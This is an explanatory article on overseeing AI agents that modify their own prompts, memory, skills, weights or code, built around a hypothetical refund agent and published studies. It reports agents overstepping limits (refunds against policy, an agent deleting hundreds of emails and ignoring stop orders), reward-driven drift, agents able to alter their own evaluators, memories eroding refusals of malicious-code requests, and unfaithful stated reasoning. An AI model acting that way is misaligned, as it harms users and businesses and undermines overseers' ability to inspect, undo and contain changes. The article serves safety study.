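# How hard it is to oversee AI agents that change their own prompts, memory, skills, weights or code

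## The parts of an agent that can change, and three tests of oversight

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program, tools and stored information that let it act over many steps. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs the tests until they pass, and a customer-service system that looks up an order, issues a refund and writes to the customer. Many agents can also change themselves by rewriting their own instructions, keeping notes for later tasks, saving procedures that worked, retraining their model or editing the program that runs it. Self-modification is any change an agent makes to part of itself that alters its later behaviour.

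Carrying something forward from past work is useful to an agent, since one that keeps nothing will make the same mistake on Friday that it made on Monday. But it makes things harder for whoever is responsible for the agent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sets out a simple safety argument for an agent that resets after every task, which is that the agent is behaving well if its current instructions are clean and its current actions are authorised, whatever happened in its past. That argument fails once an agent carries something forward, because a note from months ago can influence what it does today. A company that tested and approved an agent in March may be running a rather different one by June, even though nobody decided to change it.

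How serious this is depends a lot on which part of the agent changes. An agent has five layers that can change: its context, memory, skill library, weights and scaffold. A single task can show what each layer does.

### One task and what it leaves behind

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent. The retailer's policy allows refunds for faulty goods within thirty days and gives the agent some discretion in cases close to that limit. A customer writes that a pair of headphones stopped working after six weeks.

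The language model reads and writes the agent's text. Its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training, determine how it responds to any text. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a stateless engine. Anything the model needs to take into account must therefore be in the text it reads during that call. This text is the context, and the standing instructions in it are the prompt.

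The scaffold, an ordinary program that engineers also call a harness, puts the context together. For the headphones, it copies in the prompt with the refund policy, a list of available tools and the customer's message. It also searches the memory, a store of text and records that outlast single tasks, and adds whatever looks relevant, perhaps a note that this brand of headphones has a known fault. The model reads the context and produces a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model's next output may call a routine from the skill library, a store of executable procedures that the agent wrote or adopted earlier. One routine might check the delivery date, the warranty and the stock in a single step. After a few more rounds, the model produces a call to the payment tool and a friendly message. The customer gets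 a refund nearly two weeks past the policy's time limit and rates the conversation five out of five.

Most of what the agent held during the conversation now disappears. Ren and colleagues distinguish this temporary state (the dialogue so far, half-finished plans) from the agent's configuration, which is the weights and everything around them that is still in place when the next customer writes. They count only lasting changes to the configuration as self-improvement. The distinction is less clear when a single task runs for days, because text that enters the agent's context on the first day can influence it for the rest of the task.

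The retailer's agent learns that refunds earn high ratings. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes this hypothetical service agent, which stores its past cases, notices that refunds correlate with good feedback, and starts offering refunds to people who never asked for one. Nobody has attacked the agent, and what it learned is true, but the ratings don't include what the refunds cost the retailer. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a real agent that began approving refunds against company policy after a customer talked it into one and then left a glowing public review. The anecdote is weak evidence, though the mechanism is plausible.

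### The update rule

Researchers write the step from one version of an agent to the next as a function. In the notation of Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, it reads

Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

or, in words, new state = f(old state, record of the task, feedback).

Π is the agent before the change. It consists of an architecture (which steps run in which order), models, their contexts (including prompt and memory), and tools. The trajectory, τ, records the task as an alternating list of what the agent observed and did, here the customer's message, the order lookup, the result and the refund. Feedback, r, can be a number, such as the five-star rating, or a written comment. It can come from outside the agent or from within it, for instance from an evaluator that grades the conversation. Π′ is the agent after the change, which serves the next customer. Shao and colleagues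 use the same rule with different letters, and split the agent into model, memory, tools and workflow.

The function f can be almost anything, from a single request that the model write down what went well to a day-long training run or an edit to the scaffold's source code. It runs repeatedly, and each version of the agent produces the trajectory from which the next version comes. An agent that has begun to favour refunds, for example, issues more of them and produces more records in which a refund comes just before a high rating. These records add to the evidence for the refund lesson, even though the lesson has not improved.

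Gao and colleagues state the designer's aim as choosing f to maximize the agent's total utility over a series of tasks. Utility here is a performance score, which may combine feedback with measures such as speed and accuracy. It does not include whether anyone approved the change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting f into three steps. The agent first generates a set of candidate changes, a selection rule then picks one or none, and a separate operation commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the choice. The selection rule uses an estimate of the candidate's usefulness and a separate condition representing the safety evidence and permission the change must have.

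The customer's five-star rating is evidence only of usefulness. Chen and colleagues argue that one success may justify keeping evidence about that occasion but does not by itself authorise a general rule. That seems right, and the retailer's agent skips this separate authorisation. Separating the steps, as they do, also lets a reviewer step in when the agent proposes a change, when the selection rule chooses it or when the system commits it. A design that combines all three steps in one model call loses those opportunities.

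When an engineer rewrites an agent's prompt or a supplier ships a new model, the agent's behaviour changes, but this is not self-modification, because a person made the decision and can explain it. For a change to count, Gao and colleagues require that it depend on the agent's own experience and have a persistent effect, and that the system have some means of exploring or starting to learn by itself. They apply these criteria loosely, since full autonomy is still mostly an aspiration, and they include systems in which people start or steer the process.

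### Five layers with soft borders

Four research systems serve as the main cases, and each mainly changes one layer of the agent. Reflexion (2023) turns an agent's errors into written reflections that the model reads before its next attempt, so its changes are in memory and context. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, adds working programs to a skill library and calls them later. SEAL (2025) has a language model write its own training material and then updates the model's weights on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own source code, so its changes are in the scaffold.

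A change can be in more than one of these places at once. For example, a stored reflection stays in memory between attempts and is also in the context during an attempt. Removing it requires deleting both copies, because the model can keep reading the one in its context during the current attempt and can load the stored one in the next.

Skills are harder to classify. In Voyager a skill is a piece of code, but the agent stores it and retrieves it much as it retrieves notes, and Ding and colleagues accordingly list procedural skills among the types of memory. Ren and colleagues define a skill more broadly, as a reusable change to the agent that it can save as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, a change to the weights or a piece of control logic. On this view, where a skill is stored determines little beyond its format.

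Ding and colleagues point to two older designs that avoided this muddle, Soar and ACT-R. These hand-built models of cognition predate language models, and their architecture kept facts, events and procedures separate. In a language-model agent, all three are often the same kind of text entry with different tags, and nothing in the running system stops a lesson about procedure from overwriting a fact.

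The word "scaffold" is also loosely defined. Ren and colleagues use it for everything outside the weights, including the prompt and the memory. The narrower definition, which covers only the program, is better suited to questions of oversight because reading a program is a different task from reading ten thousand notes.

The same instruction can influence very different things, and for very different lengths of time, depending on which layer holds it. Chen and colleagues follow one instruction, to choose the fastest option for a certain user even if it costs more, through several places. On a web page, it is someone's claim and has no effect. As a stored preference, it affects how the agent treats that user. In a skill, it becomes a decision rule for repeated use, and in the template for a tool's inputs, it can affect purchases and bookings. The same is true of the refund lesson, so it makes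 sense to ask the same questions about every layer and expect different answers.

The three tests are whether people can see what changed, undo it, and limit what it affects. A layer can do well on one test and badly on another, though some published rankings combine the results into a single scale of difficulty.

### Inspectability: seeing a change and knowing what it will do

Inspectability is how well a reviewer can see a change and predict from it how the agent's behaviour will differ. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares several layers and shows that a reviewer can see a change without being able to predict its effects. A reviewer can compare an edited prompt with the old one line by line. Stored memories are also readable, but reading them does not tell the reviewer how strongly they will influence later decisions. A change to the weights leaves the instructions as they were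 but alters the model that interprets them.

A change is easy to display when it is text. If the refund lesson is stored as a plain sentence, an auditor can find it by searching for the word "refund". Predicting the agent's behavior from that sentence is much harder. The auditor can't tell from the wording whether the agent will offer refunds to one customer in a hundred or to nearly everyone who sounds annoyed, or whether it will follow the sentence or the policy in the prompt when the two conflict. To find out, the auditor would have to run the agent on the same conversations with and without the sentence and compare the results.

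Auditors can judge a change better if they know where it came from. Ding and colleagues propose storing each item along with a record of what authorised it, which users and tasks it applies to, whether anyone may revise it, which sources and transformations produced it, and which decisions it has influenced. The record would also give the item's date and its kind, ranging from evidence through preference and policy to skill and executable commitment. They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. An auditor who saw only "Refunds earn high ratings" might take it for a finding, but would trust it less if the entry also showed that it was based on eleven conversations from one week and that nobody had compared any of them with the policy.

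Tallam uses x for the agent's complete state, across all its layers, and y = O(x) for the part that reviewers observe, such as logs, readable files and behaviour. The general difficulty arises when x changes much faster than y, so that the agent drifts in ways that matter while what reviewers see stays much the same.

Review must also keep pace with the changes. An agent that writes a note after each conversation may produce more notes in an afternoon than a reviewer can read in a week, even if they are all in plain English. Tallam advises setting the review schedule by the deepest layer that is changing, not by the layer that is easiest to read. This makes more sense as a deadline than as a rule about frequency, since weights generally change less often than prompts or notes. Someone should review a change in a shallow layer before a deeper layer absorbs it, because after that, correcting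 the shallow layer no longer restores the old behaviour.

### Reversibility: undoing the change and undoing its effects

Reversibility is how completely people can undo a change. Full rollback returns the whole agent to an earlier saved state, so it loses everything it has learned since. Selective removal takes out one change and keeps the later, wanted ones. If the retailer rolls its agent back to last month, the agent loses both the refund lesson and the note about the faulty headphones.

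The reliability of a full rollback depends largely on whether it restores everything. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve systems that save and restore agents, and found that they restore different things. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save what the framework itself manages, such as the conversation history, the progress of the work and the remaining steps, but not the files the agent has been editing. Two other agents, Hermes and Cline, save mainly those files. Cline lets its user restore the files, the task history or both, so a user can end up with the current history but older files. E2B, which runs agents on isolated machines in the cloud, saves the whole machine, including its running programs.

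Wu and colleagues call all of these saved states checkpoints. In machine learning, "checkpoint" more often means a saved copy of a model's weights, so "snapshot" is a safer name for the broader category. A snapshot of the machine captures the scaffold and any notes on the disk, but not the model's weights if an outside supplier hosts the model. Anything outside the snapshot keeps its present state or comes back from another source, so the restored agent can combine parts from different dates.

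Selective removal requires knowing what a change has led to, which a snapshot doesn't show. A stored note gives rise to summaries, search indexes and ready-made prompts, and Ding and colleagues observe that deleting only the original leaves these copies usable. Chen and colleagues add to the list skills that the agent generated from the note, rules it copied elsewhere and files it shared with others. If the retailer's agent has already condensed its refund cases into a monthly summary of what customers appreciate, removing the cases changes little because the summary remains.

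Neither kind of undoing touches what the agent has already done to the world. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, build their theory on this distinction and divide the state of an agent at work into a pair, (E, W). E is what the agent has taken in and concluded, and W is the state of the outside world in so far as the agent's actions have changed it. To restore E it is enough to cut the context back to an earlier point. Whether anyone can restore W depends on the actions, which fall into four classes:

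- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file or querying a database, leave the world as it was, so there is nothing to undo.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. The agent created a file and can delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can bring things to an acceptable state: a correction after a mistaken email, or the cancellation of a booked ticket for a fee.
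- Irreversible actions allow no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost. A settled payment is one example, and the deletion of data that nobody had backed up is another.

Zhai and colleagues rightly conclude that no improvement in the model or its planning can lower these costs once the agent has acted. Only different tools can do that, such as ones that delay the irreversible step for as long as possible. They also claim that the agent's own side of the pair can always be restored. This holds for the context of a single task, which is what they have in mind, but not for a lesson that has moved from the context into summaries, skills or weights.

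The retailer's refunds lie somewhere between compensable and irreversible. The company could write to its customers and ask for the money back, but this would work only some of the time and would lose some goodwill. Restoring last month's agent recovers none of the money. In the formal model of Wu and colleagues, a rollback restores only the saved parts of the agent, and leaves its other parts and the outside world as they are at the moment of the rollback. The restored agent may even lack any record of the refunds it issued, which would make it hard to answer a customer who asks about one.

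Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback: restoring internal state, repairing a half-finished workflow, and undoing outside effects. Of the 435 works they classified, 27 offered any of these, and they judge undoing outside effects to be the rarest. Instead, they want every action to carry a reference to the stored items that justified it, so that if an item later proves bad, the owners have a limited list of decisions to repair. Without such references, the retailer cannot tell the refunds that came from the lesson from those the policy required anyway.

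### Containability: limiting what a change can reach

Containability is how well people can limit the reach of a change, including whether the change can touch the machinery that checks it.

How hard an agent is to oversee depends largely on who may change it. Some agents commit their own changes after every task, while others pass them to a separate process or wait for a person to approve them. People without permission to make changes can still influence them. The retailer's customers can't access the agent's memory, but they supply the conversations and ratings that shape the lesson it stores. A customer who understood this could shape that lesson deliberately.

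Reach also includes what a change may influence after the system has stored it. Chen and colleagues insist that permission to store something be separate from permission to let it affect a decision, but many designs don't separate the two. The retailer could reasonably let its agent record, for analysts to read, that refunds and ratings go together, and keep that record out of the context in which the agent decides about refunds. Ding and colleagues add the rule that a stored item's authority and the range of users and tasks it applies to may shrink over time but must never quietly grow. They worry, for example, that over many harmless conversations a preference for fast checkout will turn into permission to skip the confirmation of a purchase.

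A firm outer limit can make a changing agent much easier to contain. Chen and colleagues report a proposal by Zhang and Zhang that each permission should have a fixed ceiling on what it can ever authorise, however the agent later changes. If the retailer's payment service rejects every refund after thirty days unless a member of staff signs for it, it will do so whatever the agent has learned and wherever the lesson is stored. Such a limit works even on a change that no reviewer can read, which is the main reason to treat containability as a separate test. But it does not prevent needless refunds within the thirty days.

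It also works only while the agent cannot change it. Evaluators, approval rules, audit logs and snapshots are themselves code or stored data, and Chen and colleagues point out that such control records persist, shape later decisions and need governing too. If the retailer's agent can edit the script that computes its ratings, or the folder that holds its snapshots, then the auditor's comparison of old and new versions and the engineer's restored copy both depend on code or data that the agent could have altered. A good result on the other two tests is then much weaker evidence than it appears.

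## Changes to prompts and working context

The easiest way for an agent to change its behaviour is to write something that the model will read on a later call. The weights and program stay the same, and the new text takes effect as soon as the scaffold puts it in the context. How long the effect lasts depends on where the scaffold keeps the text. A note about a failed attempt may last less than an hour, while a line in the standing prompt can affect how the agent treats every customer from then on.

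### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, wanted agents to learn from failure without the expense of retraining the model. Their system has three parts: an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes a criticism of it. They work in a loop:

1. The actor attempts the task, and the scaffold keeps a record of everything it observed and did.
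2. The evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. In AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulated home, a simple rule can stand in for a judge. The rule stops an attempt if the agent keeps repeating an action with the same result, or takes more than thirty actions. In programming tasks, the model writes up to six small tests and runs its own program against them.
3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the record, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
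4. The scaffold adds this reflection to the context, and the actor starts again.

Shinn and colleagues keep between one and three reflections, because the models of 2023 could process only a limited amount of text at once. New reflections replace old ones, so a mistaken reflection lasts only until the agent has written a few more.

The results were strong for their time. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over twelve rounds of attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, it solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, it solved 77%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone, because the tests it wrote for itself missed too many errors. The loop ends as soon as those tests pass, and about 16% of the programs that passed were wrong on MBPP, compared with only about 1% on HumanEval. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent showed no sign of improving after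 four rounds and its reflections were unhelpful, so Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment.

They also removed parts of the system and tested it on fifty hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full system solved 68%. With reflections but no tests, the agent solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. Self-criticism without a decent evaluator therefore made the results worse. The retailer's agent has five-star ratings as an evaluator, but they are a poor guide to whether a refund was right.

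These scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-4 and older models. The loop is still used as a component. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) includes a Reflexion agent that stores at most three reflections. To keep lessons beyond a single task, newer systems rewrite the standing prompt.

### Rewriting the standing prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes an optimiser that improves prompts by trial and error. It picks a prompt from a pool and runs the agent on a few training tasks. A language model then uses the prompt, the record of each run, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, to propose a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same tasks, the optimiser adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger set. To avoid repeatedly revising one early favourite, the optimiser picks the next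 prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one task. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best average score.

The revised prompts can be very different from the originals. One system's original prompt was a single sentence asking the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA turned this into a page of advice with headings and examples. Under the new prompt, for instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

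Across six sets of tasks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, which retrains the weights by reinforcement learning, reached 48.9 and needed about six times as many trial runs, though it did better on competition mathematics. The prompts GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, another company's model, from 53.0 to 62.0. A prompt change can therefore spread to other agents by copying, even if they use a different model.

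A developer who runs GEPA once and reads the resulting prompt before using it is doing something close to ordinary engineering. An agent that reran GEPA every night on its own customer ratings would be modifying itself and would keep whatever wording raised the ratings.

*Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), grows the prompt as a list of short entries. A generator attempts tasks, a reflector draws lessons from the attempts, and a curator turns the lessons into new entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. Ordinary code, not a model, merges the new entries into the list, and a later step removes duplicates. Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 10.6% over strong alternatives on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

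Agrawal and colleagues count it as an advantage that their prompts are shorter than a leading rival's, but Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what matters. If Zhang and colleagues are right, better performance will mean more text for reviewers to read.

### What repeated rewriting loses

Zhang and colleagues chose a list because rewriting a whole context can destroy the information in it. They tracked Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that rewrites its accumulated advice at every step, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. By step 60 the context had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the context as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no accumulated advice.

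Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. It is a single case, and checking the file's length would have caught it. A slower loss of detail is harder to notice. They also point to earlier work on prompts for writing software tests, in which repeated optimisation kept producing nearly identical, generic instructions and dropped the details that had made the prompts useful.

Adding entries one at a time prevents sudden collapse but doesn't stop new lessons from interfering with old ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) put Qwen3 8B through three unrelated subjects in a row: tool use, finance questions and biology. GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it while optimising for biology. ACE was only slightly steadier. Neither method revisited examples from earlier subjects, so the scoring didn't penalise the loss. A retailer that tuned its agent's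 prompt only on this month's complaints would run the same risk. *RIZZ* (2026) proposes keeping a separate playbook for each family of tasks, and moving a rule into a shared playbook only after evidence from several families supports it.

An agent can also lose instructions when nobody is trying to improve anything. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read, many scaffolds compact it by replacing it with a summary written by a model. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw scaffold to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said "it lost my original instruction" (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog). The agent ignored several typed orders to stop. According to *Meta AI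 Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, the agent deleted hundreds of emails and she had to intervene physically.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. An agent was given the same kind of task in 100 sessions, with an instruction not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, down from 30.

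The instruction gets lost because the summary is meant to keep the work going. A summary that mentions cleaning up the inbox but omits the need for approval still reads like a good summary, and the agent carries on. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that out of three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times more often than descriptions of what to build. The agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but those instructions often exist only in the conversation.

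Across a wider set of tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions. When a separate step extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary afterwards, more than 90% survived. This simple fix works because the instructions no longer depend on the summarising model to include them.

### Files that describe the agent

A reflection in Reflexion serves one task. Many agents also have a file that describes their character and values, which the scaffold or a standing instruction loads into the context at the start of every session. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces default instructions that tell the agent to first read a file named SOUL.md, explaining that "this is who you are", and then a file about the user and the agent's daily notes from today and yesterday. In direct chats with its user, the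 agent also reads a file of long-term memories.

If the retailer's agent could edit such a file, the refund lesson might appear there as one added line:

`+ You care about unhappy customers, so you offer refunds early.`

Here the words affect every conversation, whereas in a reflection they would affect only the next attempt at one case. They also now describe a character trait instead of a finding about ratings, and they don't mention the evidence behind it.

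Self-description files are easy to inspect. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) presents a system that keeps them as plain text, so users can follow each edit with the tools programmers use for code. In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 25 simulated agents each have an original self-description that nobody can change and a current one that the agent may revise. The simulation saves the current version at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent has revised it. In their revisions, the agents added 111 moral rules for themselves, 27 of which were promises not to deceive themselves.

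Ng and colleagues warn that such a promise is not evidence that the agent behaves differently. The simulation does not enforce the rules, and showing an agent its old and new descriptions side by side may lead it to think it should change. How often an agent revises its description also depends on the reflection threshold set in the scaffold. In short runs with one seed each, five agents changed their descriptions when the threshold was low and only one did when it was high.

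Permission to edit these files varies widely. The SOUL.md file in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ends with an instruction not to modify it. But a few lines earlier, it describes the agent's files as its memory and includes an instruction to update them, so the protection depends on how the model interprets the conflict. In *L3M* (2026), a scaffold for agents that extend themselves, the software enforces the restriction. Several agents can share one self-description, and only a human command can publish a change to the shared version. Each agent can still edit its own copy, which goes into its system prompt. The restriction therefore keeps one agent's refund lesson from reaching the others, but the lesson stays in the prompt of the agent that wrote it.

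### Whether the written lesson explains the behaviour

Shinn and colleagues hoped that written reflections would make agents easier to diagnose, and that people could monitor the reflections before an agent used a tool. One of their examples shows why this is difficult. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent took the mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It wrote in its reflection that it had searched in the wrong order and should find the lamp first, then the mug. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, then turned on the lamp and succeeded. The reflection probably helped because it mentioned that the lamp was on desk 1. A reviewer who took the stated lesson at face value would have misunderstood both the failure and the fix.

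In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of such lessons matters. They tampered with the stored experience that four systems learn from, using 13 models and nine sets of tasks. When they emptied the records of past attempts or swapped in irrelevant ones, performance usually dropped sharply. Tampering with the written lessons made little difference. In one system that stores only lessons, removing them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with unrelated advice or strings of symbols barely did, so having some text there apparently helped more than its content.

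Reviewers still can't ignore the lessons. Zhao and colleagues mostly measured whether the agent completed its task, and an agent that gives away too many refunds may complete every task. They also found cases where a lesson led the agent away from what the user had asked for. Text that looks harmless can also have a very large effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for additions to a prompt that would make a model fail without contradicting its instructions. The result included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut the accuracy of GPT-5 Mini on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied out the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. Reviewers comparing the prompts line by line would see the added remarks immediately, but few would predict the damage.

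The reasoning that a model writes before it answers does not always reveal what influenced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a suggested answer to a question and checking whether a model that follows the suggestion mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates for the models it covers, but its overall rate was 69.7% under one automatic grading method and 82.6% under another, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

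*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to get the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the influence of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. In the refund case, the choice takes no difficult reasoning, so the model could offer a refund for one reason and write down another.

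Experiments are more informative than explanations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in several ways and reruns the model up to thirty times on each version. It found, for example, that a model had helped an employee get around a safety review because a line in its prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Each full investigation costs one or two dollars, so the retailer could afford to test its refund line the same way.

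Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has better information than another model about why it acts as it does. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, and each model's behaviour was as predictable to the other as to itself. If this holds for larger models, an agent's criticism of its own work deserves no more trust than an outsider's assessment of the same record.

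### Removing the text and limiting its reach

Changes to text are easy to undo if someone has kept the old version. Ren and colleagues describe changes outside the model as typically faster and more easily reversible than changes to its weights, which is clearly true of prompts. GEPA records which prompt each new one came from, so a developer can return to any ancestor still on file. Removing a single lesson is easier in ACE, where it is usually one entry with its own identifier, than in a prompt that a model has completely rewritten, where it may have affected the wording of several paragraphs.

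Clearing the context removes a change completely only if the agent has not copied it elsewhere or acted on it. The agent may have copied the refund line into a stored note. An experiment by Tallam suggests that restoring an old self-description may not restore the old behaviour once the agent has gathered new memories. Even within one conversation, deleting the line leaves the record of refunds the agent has already offered. That record may well keep the habit going, since Zhao and colleagues found that agents rely far more on such records than on written lessons. If refunds still earn high ratings, the agent can also learn the same lesson again the following week.

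Limits written only in the agent's context are weak. The email instruction was lost, and the orders to stop, which were also text, had no more effect. If the mail service had required confirmation from Yue's phone before each batch of deletions, the omission from the summary would not have mattered. A payment service that requires a staff signature for late refunds gives the same kind of protection. Such checks cover only the actions that pass through them, though. An agent that has learned to please customers with refunds could still coach them on what to write to get a staff member to sign.

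## Changes to long-term memory

The model receives the standing prompt on every call, but it receives most of what an agent has stored from its past only when the scaffold retrieves it. A customer-service agent might have a hundred thousand notes and read five of them while handling a request about headphones. Memory can therefore hold many more changes than the prompt, but it is harder to predict when a given change will reach the model.

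### From conversation to memory and back

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, reduce the use of memory to two operations, reading and writing:

a = π(u, W, R(M, u))

M′ = WRITE(M, W, u, a)

Here u is the user's message, W is the recent conversation and M is the stored memory. R picks out the entries in M that look relevant to the message. The model, π, reads all of this and produces the reply, a. WRITE then produces M′, the memory for the next turn. The model's weights don't change.

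Inside those two operations there are several steps. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe how memory systems such as mem0, an open-source package, carry them out:

1. When a message arrives, the software searches the store for related memories.
2. A language model reads the message, a few recent ones and the memories from the search, and writes new entries. These can be facts ("Alice moved to Lyon"), corrections of older facts or a summary of the whole session.
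3. The software turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and adds it to an index.
4. When a later message arrives, the software finds the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the message and copies their text into the context.

The model sees old entries when it writes new ones, so it writes new memories from old ones. In one run on benchmark conversations with 2,795 turns, the model wrote 967 entries of its own. Anyone reading such a store sees mostly paraphrase, and its meaning drifts as it is summarised again. For example, after two rounds of summarising, "Refunded because the headphones were faulty; customer happy" can become "customers appreciate quick refunds", which no longer mentions the fault.

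### Why reading every entry is not enough

Memories are usually plain text, so an auditor with enough time could read them all. But the auditor wouldn't know which ones the model will see, because that depends on how closely each memory resembles future messages. *ActMem* (2026) gives an example in which a user who owns a puppy asks about buying plants. The puppy is relevant because some plants are poisonous to dogs, but a search can miss that memory because it has little text in common with the question. A search could also retrieve a memory that doesn't apply. For example, a note that unhappy customers like a quick gesture could turn up in a conversation about a late parcel, where nobody had thought of offering a refund.

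The number of memories an agent retrieves can also change its answers. In an experiment in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent correctly answered 50 to a question when given one to eight stored examples. With twelve or more, it answered 100 because it copied a doubling step that the examples had linked to the words "on Tuesday". An engineer who raised the retrieval limit from eight to twelve would have changed the answer without editing any memories.

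Most systems retrieve the same number of memory entries, k, for every conversation. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that a retailer using such a system can't tell from its logs whether any entry helps, even if they record what was retrieved for each conversation and how the conversation ended. Suppose that k is two and that 70% of conversations end well. Perhaps 50% would have ended well with no memories, and each entry adds ten percentage points. Or perhaps 90% would have ended well, and each entry subtracts ten points. Both accounts predict 70%, and a longer log doesn't help, because every new conversation also uses two entries. In general, adding any amount s to the value of every entry and subtracting k × s from the success rate without memories leaves all the predictions unchanged. The retailer may still be able to learn from the log that one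 entry is better than another.

Behnam checked 55 configurations of fourteen standard memory benchmarks and could not determine the value of any individual entry in any of them. The proof uses only the record of which entries the scaffold retrieved together, so it also applies to other outcomes, such as whether the agent offered a refund. The remedy is to vary the number of entries retrieved. On one large shared store, combining this with sometimes including relevant entries that the system had neglected raised the share of entries with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on that store but rose by 2.7 points on another benchmark.

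As with a line in a prompt, the best evidence about a suspicious entry comes from running the agent with and without it, which *ConMem* (2026) proposes. But each test covers only one entry and one question, and the Tuesday example suggests that entries can have an effect together that none has alone. A store of ten thousand entries contains about fifty million pairs, which is too many to test.

### What accumulated memories did to refusals and refunds

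In three experiments, Shao and colleagues measured how memory changes an agent's behaviour. The experiments differ in how much of the memory the researchers wrote.

In the coding experiment, the agent wrote all of its own memory. SE-Agent, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, over three rounds and recorded strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave the model these memories along with 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% without the memories. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the memories, the remaining quarter of the answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The memories came from ordinary bug-fixing, so an auditor reading them would have had little reason to expect this effect.

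The cause of the drop is less clear. The prompt for the first test was one sentence calling the model a helpful coding assistant. The prompt for the second also told it to learn from earlier successful tasks and use their strategies in the current one. That instruction may account for part of the effect, and so may the mere presence of a long text about getting tasks done. A control with the same wording and irrelevant memories would have helped to separate these causes. This matters because Zhao, Wang and colleagues found cases in which unrelated text worked nearly as well as an agent's own lessons.

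Shao and colleagues tested seven models on histories they wrote by hand. Each of the 40 cases, set in sales, customer service, medicine or finance, had three successful and three failed past interactions and a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had scored well before but went against the interests of the user or the business. When a user had been shot, one medical agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing. Without memory, none of the seven models made such a choice in any case.

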